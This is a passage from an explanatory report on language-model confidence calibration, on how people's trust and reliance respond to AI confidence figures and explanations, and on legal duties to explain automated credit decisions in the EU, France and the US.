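Other features of the test limit what the ranking means. The test counts a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, but most refusals came from models declining to quote copyrighted text, which has little to do with uncertainty. On the unknowable questions, models tended to give 25% confidence but were right considerably more often. The paper treats this as underconfidence, though some of the answers may have been easier to guess than intended.

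### Hard questions, small models and newer models

Models become more overconfident as questions get harder. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. When the models had to guess an age at death to within one year, their confidence was 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. When they had to guess it to within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, which arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

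Small models can be extremely overconfident. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options each. The models were right 16% to 29% of the time, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher. It was also 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities for the same answers. On easier tasks, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities and sometimes worse. With one prompt wording, one model gave a readable confidence number in fewer than 5% of its responses on three of the five datasets. Averaging only the readable numbers would have hidden this.

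Newer and larger models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that answer questions as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence above 90. Its confidence averaged about 98, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated and used a wider range of confidence scores.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, set a much harder task. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, then tried to settle them. Of these, 87 were clearly stated and still open. Its average stated probability of settling them was 0.617, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning each conjecture a probability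 of 0.5.

Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher and 5 of the other 70, so starting with the highest-rated problems would have helped a mathematician. This evidence is limited, because there were only nine successes and several had closely related proofs. The way the problems were selected may also have inflated the overconfidence, since a model that picks problems it finds promising will tend to pick ones where it has overestimated its chances.

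An AUROC of that size is typical. Yona and colleagues find that published figures for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a model that withholds its uncertain answers, with good calibration, an AUROC of 0.71 and an initial error rate of 25%. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still have to withhold about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. The two strong models in the trivia test reach or come close to that level, but they made few errors and were tested on fairly well-known facts, while Yona and colleagues are concerned with obscure ones. Several of the published figures also come from older models such as GPT-4.

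### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can reward a model for good confidence during training. A common reward is

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.04 at 0.2. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that this reward lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but did not raise its AUROC. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's responses had a confidence below 0.5. Training of this kind reinforces only what a model already tries, so low values rarely earned a reward, and the model learned to shift its usual high figures instead of telling its answers apart. Both measures improved when the researchers first trained it on examples from the whole range of confidence.

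Cacioli's experiment with the small Gemma model supports the same conclusion. He trained it on questions it usually got right, so nearly all the examples had high confidence, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he added the questions it usually got wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.774. He had not originally planned this second attempt, and it had drawbacks. The model's stated confidence was now almost always 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

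### Where the stated number comes from

Kumaran and colleagues found evidence, mainly in the larger Gemma model, that a model forms an estimate of its confidence while answering rather than only when someone asks for it. The estimate forms at the line break just after the answer, before the model has read any request for a rating, and the model retrieves it later. When the researchers replaced the activations at that point with those from a low-confidence question, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Blocking the model's attention to the question and answer when it stated its confidence made hardly any difference.

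The stored estimate is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations after the answer explained 38%. But the estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, since token probabilities separated this model's right and wrong answers slightly better than its stated confidence did.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) suggest that models' activations contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence does. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a simple probe could predict from the activations how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another could predict its stated confidence. But the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns, so stated confidence could rise without a change in expected accuracy.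 Using the first probe's estimate to adjust the stated confidence improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

The two studies asked for confidence in different ways, which may explain why the link to accuracy looks weaker in the second. Kumaran and colleagues asked the model for its confidence after it had answered. For the comparison of patterns, Miao and Ungar asked the model how likely it was to answer correctly but didn't let it answer, so it had no answer to evaluate.

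## Calibrated trust: how people respond to confidence figures and explanations

A perfectly calibrated confidence figure doesn't help people who misread it. A loan officer who sees a refusal with a confidence of 0.80 might treat it as certain, or discount it because the software made a mistake last week. She might also pay more attention to the length of the explanation beside it than to the figure. Her decisions depend on how likely she thinks the output is to be right.

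### Trust, reliance and 100 recommendations

*Trust* here means how reliable a user believes a system to be, and *reliance* means acting on its output. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) separates the two because people who report more trust don't always rely on a system more sensibly. John Lee and Katrina See (2004), writing about automation in general, called trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. For individual decisions, trust has to match the system's reliability in each case. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a user is 80% sure of every answer, the user is correct about the AI on average but can't tell which answers to reject.

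In 2021, Alon Jacovi and colleagues added the condition that trust be *warranted*, meaning that the system's trustworthiness causes it. A user who is 80% sure of the same AI because its website looks professional has the right level of trust by luck, and would trust a worse AI just as much.

*Overreliance* means accepting an output that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting one that is right. Suppose an AI recommends granting or refusing 100 loans, and 80 of its recommendations are right. An officer accepts 50 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, and reverses the other 40, of which 30 were right and 10 were wrong. She gets 60 cases right, made up of the 50 right recommendations she accepted and the 10 wrong ones she reversed. When the bank adds explanations, she accepts 70 recommendations instead of 60.

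| | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Useful rise | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Harmless rise | 55 | 15 | 60 |
| Harmful rise | 50 | 20 | 50 |

Her average trust rises by the same amount each time, so a study that reports only this average can't show whether the explanations helped.

Accuracy alone can also mislead. An officer who accepted everything would make 80 correct decisions, more than in any row of the table, although she would catch none of the AI's errors. If an AI is much better than its users, almost anything that makes them accept more of its output will raise their accuracy. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) cites an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was right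 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's judgments, right or wrong, and their accuracy rose.

### Judging an answer by its wording

Chatbots rarely display a confidence figure, so users have to judge an answer by how it is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people do this. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities but didn't show it to participants. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

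Of these people, 122 read explanations that the models had written without instructions about certainty. On the exam questions, these readers mostly overestimated how often the models were right. Their estimates barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence distinguished them fairly well.

The other 179 read explanations in which the model stated that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". This wording and the length of the explanation, which the researchers varied separately, both strongly affected their estimates. People were more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in answers with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when they saw only a nine-word statement of the answer and the model's certainty. But the long explanations didn't help them recognise errors. The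 AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, where 0.5 is chance. The extra trust was unwarranted, because the researchers had set the length without regard to whether the answer was right.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, by keeping only the existing judgments in which the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" fitted a confidence of up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" anything higher. Each cell in the table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better), followed by the AUROC (higher is better).

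| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's, from token probabilities | 0.104 / 0.75 | 0.154 / 0.75 | 0.141 / 0.78 |
| People's, with default explanations | 0.264 / 0.59 | 0.291 / 0.60 | 0.165 / 0.59 |
| People's, with matched wording | 0.150 / 0.69 | 0.225 / 0.65 | 0.111 / 0.69 |

These figures make the results look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUROC 0.65, which is still better than with default explanations.

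The matched explanations can also give false reasons for doubt, because the researchers got unsure explanations by instructing the model to write why it was not sure. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might then move in different directions, which is impossible. Readers would learn the right level of doubt from a false reason. Another 81 people read default explanations that the model had reworded to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar. Models can therefore convey doubt without inventing reasons for it. All three models are now old, and newer ones may word their explanations differently.

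### Learning to correct a misleading scale

Language models are often overconfident, so it matters whether users can learn to discount their confidence figures. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots, with a confidence figure, decided whether the AI was right, and found out whether they were correct. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

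The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scale varied. On the standard scale, confidence above 50% indicated that the AI was probably right. This threshold was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. On the reversed scale, low confidence indicated a right answer.

| Scale | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
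| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence well enough that they ended up as accurate as people with the standard scale. The reversed scale was much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants who used it got no more than 60% right, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

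Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the probability that the user gives to its being right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the user's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the user responds to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the user's error, g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

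new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α and β set how quickly a person adapts, and they differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong. At the start, the average participant had a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69, so a stated confidence of 90% made them about 89% sure. If the AI then turns out to be wrong, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59, based on the average learning rates estimated for wrong answers in the overconfident group (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w). The next time the AI gives 90%, the participant is only 82% sure.

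In the reversed group, successful learners ended with a clearly negative w, meaning that they had learned to read the scale in reverse. The others ended with a w of almost exactly zero. They had stopped believing that high confidence was a good sign but had not realised that it was a bad one, so they ignored the figure. Mayne and colleagues found reversed scales in real language models.

The experiment made learning unusually easy. Someone who knew the scale could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, but real language models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much less reliably. Participants also got immediate feedback, whereas a loan officer waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

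Experienced people learn more slowly in a messier setting. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents. On some questions, an agent could answer for its team without asking anyone, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could silence an agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so, but only 9% of the decisions to silence an agent came at the best moment, and 73% came too late.

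### Confidence per answer, per step and per word

A language model's answer usually contains several claims, and a single figure can't show which of them is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three more or less detailed ways of showing uncertainty. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of a small version of GPT-4o, which was right on four of them. Participants could click on links in the answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw the same answers with one of these displays:

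- *Per answer.* A red bar showed one figure for the whole response, which the researchers had obtained by asking the model for it.
- *Per reasoning step.* A diagram showed the main claim in one box and the arguments for and against it in connected boxes. Each box had its own figure, again from the model's own report.
- *Per word.* A red background marked uncertain words, with darker red for more uncertainty. Participants could set a threshold to hide the weaker markings.

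The figures for single words came from token probabilities. If a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the program takes their geometric mean, 0.76, and subtracts it from 1 to get an uncertainty of 0.24.

| | No uncertainty shown | Per answer | Per step | Per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | **73.0%** |
| Clicked on a link | 55.7% | no significant change | **31.8%** | no significant change |
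| Searched the web | 34.2% | no significant change | **24.7%** | no significant change |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | **4.09** | **3.96** | 4.16 |
| Correct answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Figures in bold differ significantly from those of the group without uncertainty information. None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate.

Marking single words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (88.6%, compared with 82.7% without markings) and when it was wrong (57.3%, compared with 51.7%). The two increases nearly cancel out, which makes this a real example of the harmless rise in the table of 100 recommendations. One reason may be that a low token probability can reflect a choice of wording instead of a doubtful fact. Some participants found that the markings showed them where to check, while others called them "visual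 noise".

The diagram of reasoning steps made people check less, and Villavicencio and colleagues worry that people treated it as a substitute for independent evidence. But people with the diagram still searched the web in 33.9% of cases when the AI was wrong, compared with 15.7% when it was right. Without any display, people searched in about a third of cases, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The diagram may therefore have mostly prevented unnecessary searches. People shown a single figure for the whole answer also reported searching more often when the AI was wrong (51.2% of cases) than when it was right (39.7%).

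The study can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in layout and in how the researchers obtained the figures. The researchers argue that, in practice, each level of detail needs its own method. They also left the figures uncalibrated, as a real chatbot's might be, so better-calibrated figures could have had different effects.

### Why calibrated trust may not improve decisions

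Zhang and colleagues showed that people can trust a model more appropriately without making better decisions. They asked 72 people to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person in American census data earned more than 50,000 dollars. Participants first made their own prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use a model's prediction, which some of them could not see before choosing. Half the participants saw the model's confidence as a frequency, for example that it was right 8 times out of 10 on similar people.

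When people weren't shown the model's confidence, they chose the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Seeing the confidence figure led them to choose the model much more often when its confidence was above 80%, as they should if their trust is calibrated. This happened even when they couldn't see the model's prediction. But the figure did not make their final decisions more accurate.

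The reason is probably that people and the model found the same cases hard. Suppose a model is right in 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and a person alone is right in 75% and 55%. If half the cases are hard, the model is right 75% of the time and the person 65%, matching the overall figures in the experiment. Someone with perfectly calibrated trust would know that the model is unreliable on the hard cases, but should still follow it, because 60% is better than 55%. Confidence figures can improve decisions only if the person is more likely than the model to be right in some cases. If this person were right in 70% of the hard cases, they could decide those alone, leave the easy ones to the model, and be right 80% of the time overall.

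The same problem arose in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. When participants overruled a model on exam questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped them notice doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to supply better ones.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give people an advantage by withholding marital status, the most useful fact, from one version of the model and telling participants they had done so. This made little difference, perhaps because the model was almost as accurate without it.

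People also have to judge correctly how likely they are to be right themselves, because overconfidence can lead them to reject good advice and underconfidence can lead them to accept bad advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of visual puzzles. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 81.8% of the time if they had given their own answer the lowest confidence rating, and 35.9% of the time if they had given it the highest.

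Ma and colleagues therefore tried to calibrate the user instead of the AI. Asking people to think of the opposite answer made their self-confidence more accurate, as did feedback on their calibration. People found thinking of the opposite more demanding and liked it less. In a later experiment with an AI adviser, calibrating self-confidence reduced underreliance and improved performance, but did not reduce overreliance. This suggests that calibration mainly helped people who had been too sure of themselves to accept good advice.

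People may not make full use of confidence figures even when the figures are useful. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, participants who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer solved 60.5% of the visual puzzles. The researchers later calculated that a simple rule would have solved 69.5% on the same data. The rule took the AI's most likely answer if it was far enough ahead of the AI's second choice, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the researchers did not test the rule on new people.

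### The dispute over explanations

Many researchers hoped explanations would help people recognise wrong outputs. For instance, seeing that no feature contributes much to a prediction should make the user cautious. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the same income task by showing people a bar for each feature's Shapley value. The bars did not calibrate people's trust or improve their accuracy, but only nine people saw them, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

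The loan formula shows why such bars may fail to convey uncertainty. An applicant with an income of 44,000 euros, a debt of 10,000 and 2 years in the job has contributions of +4.4, −2.0 and +0.6. With the constant of −3, these add up to a score of 0, which favours neither approval nor refusal. But the bars are long, and a reader has to do the addition to see that the total is 0.

Later work raised the worry that explanations increase overreliance on wrong suggestions. Ma and colleagues list several studies that found this effect, including a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. Ma's group attributes it to users who don't engage with an explanation and take its mere presence as a sign that the system is trustworthy. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues replied in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. On this view, an explanation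 reduces overreliance if it makes the answer easier to verify, and does little if reading it is as much work as solving the problem.

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer it accompanies. They gave 27 students puzzles that involved finding the missing picture in a pattern. The students first solved each puzzle alone, and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture had influenced another model.

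| | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the answer made people more accurate and seeing the explanation made them more confident, but neither did both. Hong and Roth found much the same when people predicted GPT-4's answers using its explanations. The rise of 0.20 points is small but statistically significant. The explanations didn't improve people's accuracy any more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, although a study of this size could easily have missed such a difference.

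A second experiment with 100 students compared different kinds of help on ten similar puzzles, six of which the AI got right. Students with no help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those who saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. There were no significant differences between students who saw only the answer and those who also saw a text, a heatmap or probabilities. Accepting every AI answer would have given a score of 60%.

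### Explanations that are cheap to check

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result when they replaced the puzzles with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT. Eighty students answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
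| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations made people accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones, reducing both underreliance and overreliance. Only the people who saw these explanations scored above the 60% they would have got by accepting every answer. Even they left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The probabilities didn't help, probably in part because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

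These results fit the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. A reader can check an argument about a text step by step against the text itself. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest that how well the form of the explanation matches that of the task may matter.

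However, the experiments don't test this idea directly. Nobody measured how much effort checking took, and the two tasks also differed in the model, the quality of its explanations and how well its probabilities reflected its errors. The expert explanations count against the simplest version of the idea, because they were also arguments in words about the same questions but helped much less. Explanations may need to be easy to check in order to help, but how well they expose a faulty step probably matters too. An experiment could test this by keeping the model and the questions the same and varying only how long an explanation takes to check.

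The quiz tournaments provide some evidence about people who knew their subject. On some questions, teams agreed on their own answer, then saw the answers of two AI agents with confidence figures and explanations, and made a final choice. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent used the right method but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen, with 87%. A team going by confidence would have chosen carbon. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can check the explanations in a few seconds, since the midpoint is element 7, nitrogen.

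Teams answered 42.8% of these questions correctly at first and 81.7% in the end. Picking one of the two agents at random would have given 59.4%, and even picking a correct agent whenever there was one would have given 77.6%. Unlike the people who predicted incomes, the players often knew things that the AI did not. Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion only 1.7% of the time and failed to adopt a correct suggestion 3.9% of the time. When teams based their choice on the confidence figures, they were right only 52.3% of the time, partly because one agent's 90% confidence did not mean the same as another's.

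Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited particular clues from the question. This would fit the idea that checkable explanations help, but Gor and colleagues observed the players without varying the explanations, and agents may have cited more clues on easier questions.

People can trust an explanation more than they should because it contains details they can check. Gor and colleagues analysed which properties of an explanation predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that people would choose its answer. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs of a right answer. People's choices depended more on whether the explanation contained quotations and resembled the question in its wording. Citing evidence from the question was the only property that ranked highly as a predictor of both. A model could quote a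 clue accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so checking the quotation is not enough to verify the answer.

Agreement can also mislead people. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer while a correct suggestion was available, the team failed to adopt the correct answer in 64.5% of cases. The agreement gave the team a reason not to look closely at the explanation for the correct suggestion.

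An explanation of a loan decision may help a loan officer catch an error in the data, but not a mistaken forecast based on correct data. If the explanation cites the applicant's debt of 10,000 euros, she can look up the debt and may discover that the applicant has already paid it off. But she can't look up whether the applicant would repay a new loan.

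## What the law requires people to be told about automated decisions

A loan officer can look up the debt that an explanation cites, but refused applicants have only what the bank sends them, so the bank's legal duty to inform them matters. The table sorts the requirements of four rules by the three kinds of information.

| Rule | Changes that would alter the decision | Causes of the decision | Reliability |
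|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | No duty, but a court may accept them as an explanation | Which data the program used and how | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing |
| French Digital Republic Act (public bodies) | Nothing | The data, the operations and the weights in the person's case | Nothing |
| US Regulation B (lenders) | Nothing | The principal reasons for the refusal | Nothing |

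### The GDPR and the dispute over a right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them, and for its significance and likely consequences. This right covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If the bank needs such a decision to enter into a contract, Article 22 also lets the applicant contest it, give their own view and have a person intervene.

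Lawyers long disagreed about whether this gives people a right to have a particular decision explained. The preamble mentions such a right but isn't binding, and the articles don't use the word "explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2016 that the right did not exist, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), decided in February 2025 that it does.

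### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose the logic of the assessment. The company objected that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

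An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told CK enough. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose. Although the company had only supplied a score, it couldn't leave the explanation to the phone operator. The CJEU had held in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another firm relies heavily on it.

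An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that CK get the data the company had used about her (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert proposed that she also get a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

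The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't refuse to explain its program on the grounds that it is complicated. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the program used and how.

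The loan formula is short, but the bank would still do better to explain it in words: "We used your income, your debt and your years in the job. Each 1,000 euros of debt counts against you twice as much as 1,000 euros of income counts for you. A year in the job counts as much as 3,000 euros of income." This accurately describes the causes of the decision. For a neural network that treats debt differently at different incomes, the explanation would have to be longer or rougher.

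### What the judgment permits and who may see the secret

The CJEU also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. The ruling permits counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them.

It also leaves some doubt about what counts as a result. If the result is the decision, the bank could write that an income of 44,000 euros would have secured the loan. If the result is the score, the bank could write that another 1,000 euros of income would have raised the score by 0.1. Applicants who don't know that they are 1.4 points short can't tell from the second explanation how much more income they needed. National courts will have to decide whether that explanation is enough.

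Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that wants to protect a trade secret, or other people's data, has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court could therefore examine the formula without CK ever seeing it.

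The Vienna court also questioned whether the explanation was faithful. The company had told CK that her score was good, though its assessment had found her not creditworthy, so the court suspected that the information was false. It said a right of access would be worthless if companies could answer requests with incorrect information. The judgment requires the company to explain how its actual assessment reached a different result from the one it reported, but not to give CK everything she would need to check that explanation herself.

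### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a loan officer makes the final decision after genuinely considering the case, the decision is no longer fully automated and the GDPR's Article 15(1)(h) may not apply. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader in this respect because it covers decisions an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. If such a decision seriously affects someone, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

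Article 86 covers credit scorers because the Act treats AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. An explanation under Article 86 could be that the officer refused the application because of the model's score of −1.4 and for no other reason. This would tell the applicant who or what made the difference, which neither an attribution nor a counterfactual reveals. Article 86 doesn't mention changes that would have altered the decision.

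It is uncertain whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this article and for most duties concerning high-risk systems. In July 2026, the EU published the AI Omnibus, which amends the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scorers. A law firm's briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that the provisions the Omnibus did not postpone took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it seems to be in force.

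However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that none of its systems are high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 does not yet require it to explain anything. The applicant could reply that the Act's annex already lists credit scoring, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. The applicant's reading fits the list of postponed provisions better, but the bank's has some basis. Until a court decides, an applicant whose refusal was fully automated is safer relying on the GDPR.

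The AI Act does require developers of high-risk systems to state a system's accuracy, but in instructions for use that are meant for the bank. This requirement is in the postponed sections, and even after December 2027 the bank won't have to pass the figures on to applicants. Applicants could use these figures, because someone contesting a refusal has a better case if the model is often wrong about people like them.

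France requires more detail from public bodies. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, people can ask how and to what extent an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which data it used, where the data came from and what operations it carried out. The body must also give the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights as applied to the person's case. If the bank were a public body, the law would come close to requiring it to disclose the attribution of +3.0 for income, −2.0 for debt and +0.6 for years in the job. The law also covers decisions in which an algorithm only assists an official.

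### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, they must give the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell an applicant that their score was too low. Lenders generally list up to four reasons. The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so American applicants don't have to show that the decision was fully automated.

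The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars about lenders that use complex models. The first, from 2022, stated that lenders may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. The second, from 2023, warned lenders not to choose a reason from the agency's sample form unless it fits. For example, the form's "excessive obligations in relation to income" would misdescribe the loan formula, in which each 1,000 euros of debt lowers the score by 0.2 points whatever the applicant's income.

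The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* (2025) lists them all. The agency wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that it should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them. The American Bankers Association welcomed the decision, arguing that the agency had often presented binding rules as guidance to avoid the public consultation that such rules require.

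Regulation B still requires specific reasons after the withdrawal, with no exception for neural networks. The CFPB (2025) described its guidance as non-binding, and its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute the content of any of the documents. A lender that can't find out why its model refused someone therefore still has a legal problem, even though the federal circular on this point has been withdrawn. In the EU, by contrast, the principle that complexity is no excuse comes from a binding judgment.

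### Two letters to the same applicant

Suppose the bank operated in the United States and compared the applicant with people who just pass. Its letter might read:

> We are unable to grant your loan. The principal reasons are:
>
> 1. Amount of debt
> 2. Income
> 3. Length of employment

A letter with a counterfactual might read:

> We cannot grant your loan. If your income had been 44,000 euros instead of 30,000, with the same debt and time in your job, our model would have granted it.

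The first letter tells the applicant what counted against them, but not how much has to change. They might pay off 4,000 euros of debt, enough to match the average borrower who just passes, without knowing that their score would rise only to −0.6 and the bank would refuse them again. To reach 0 by matching that average borrower, they would also have to earn 3,000 euros more and stay in the job for another year.

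The second letter gives them a target but leaves out that debt was the main factor against them, and that paying off 7,000 euros would also have secured the loan. Its only warning against changing employers to earn more is the phrase "the same time in your job", which is easy to miss.

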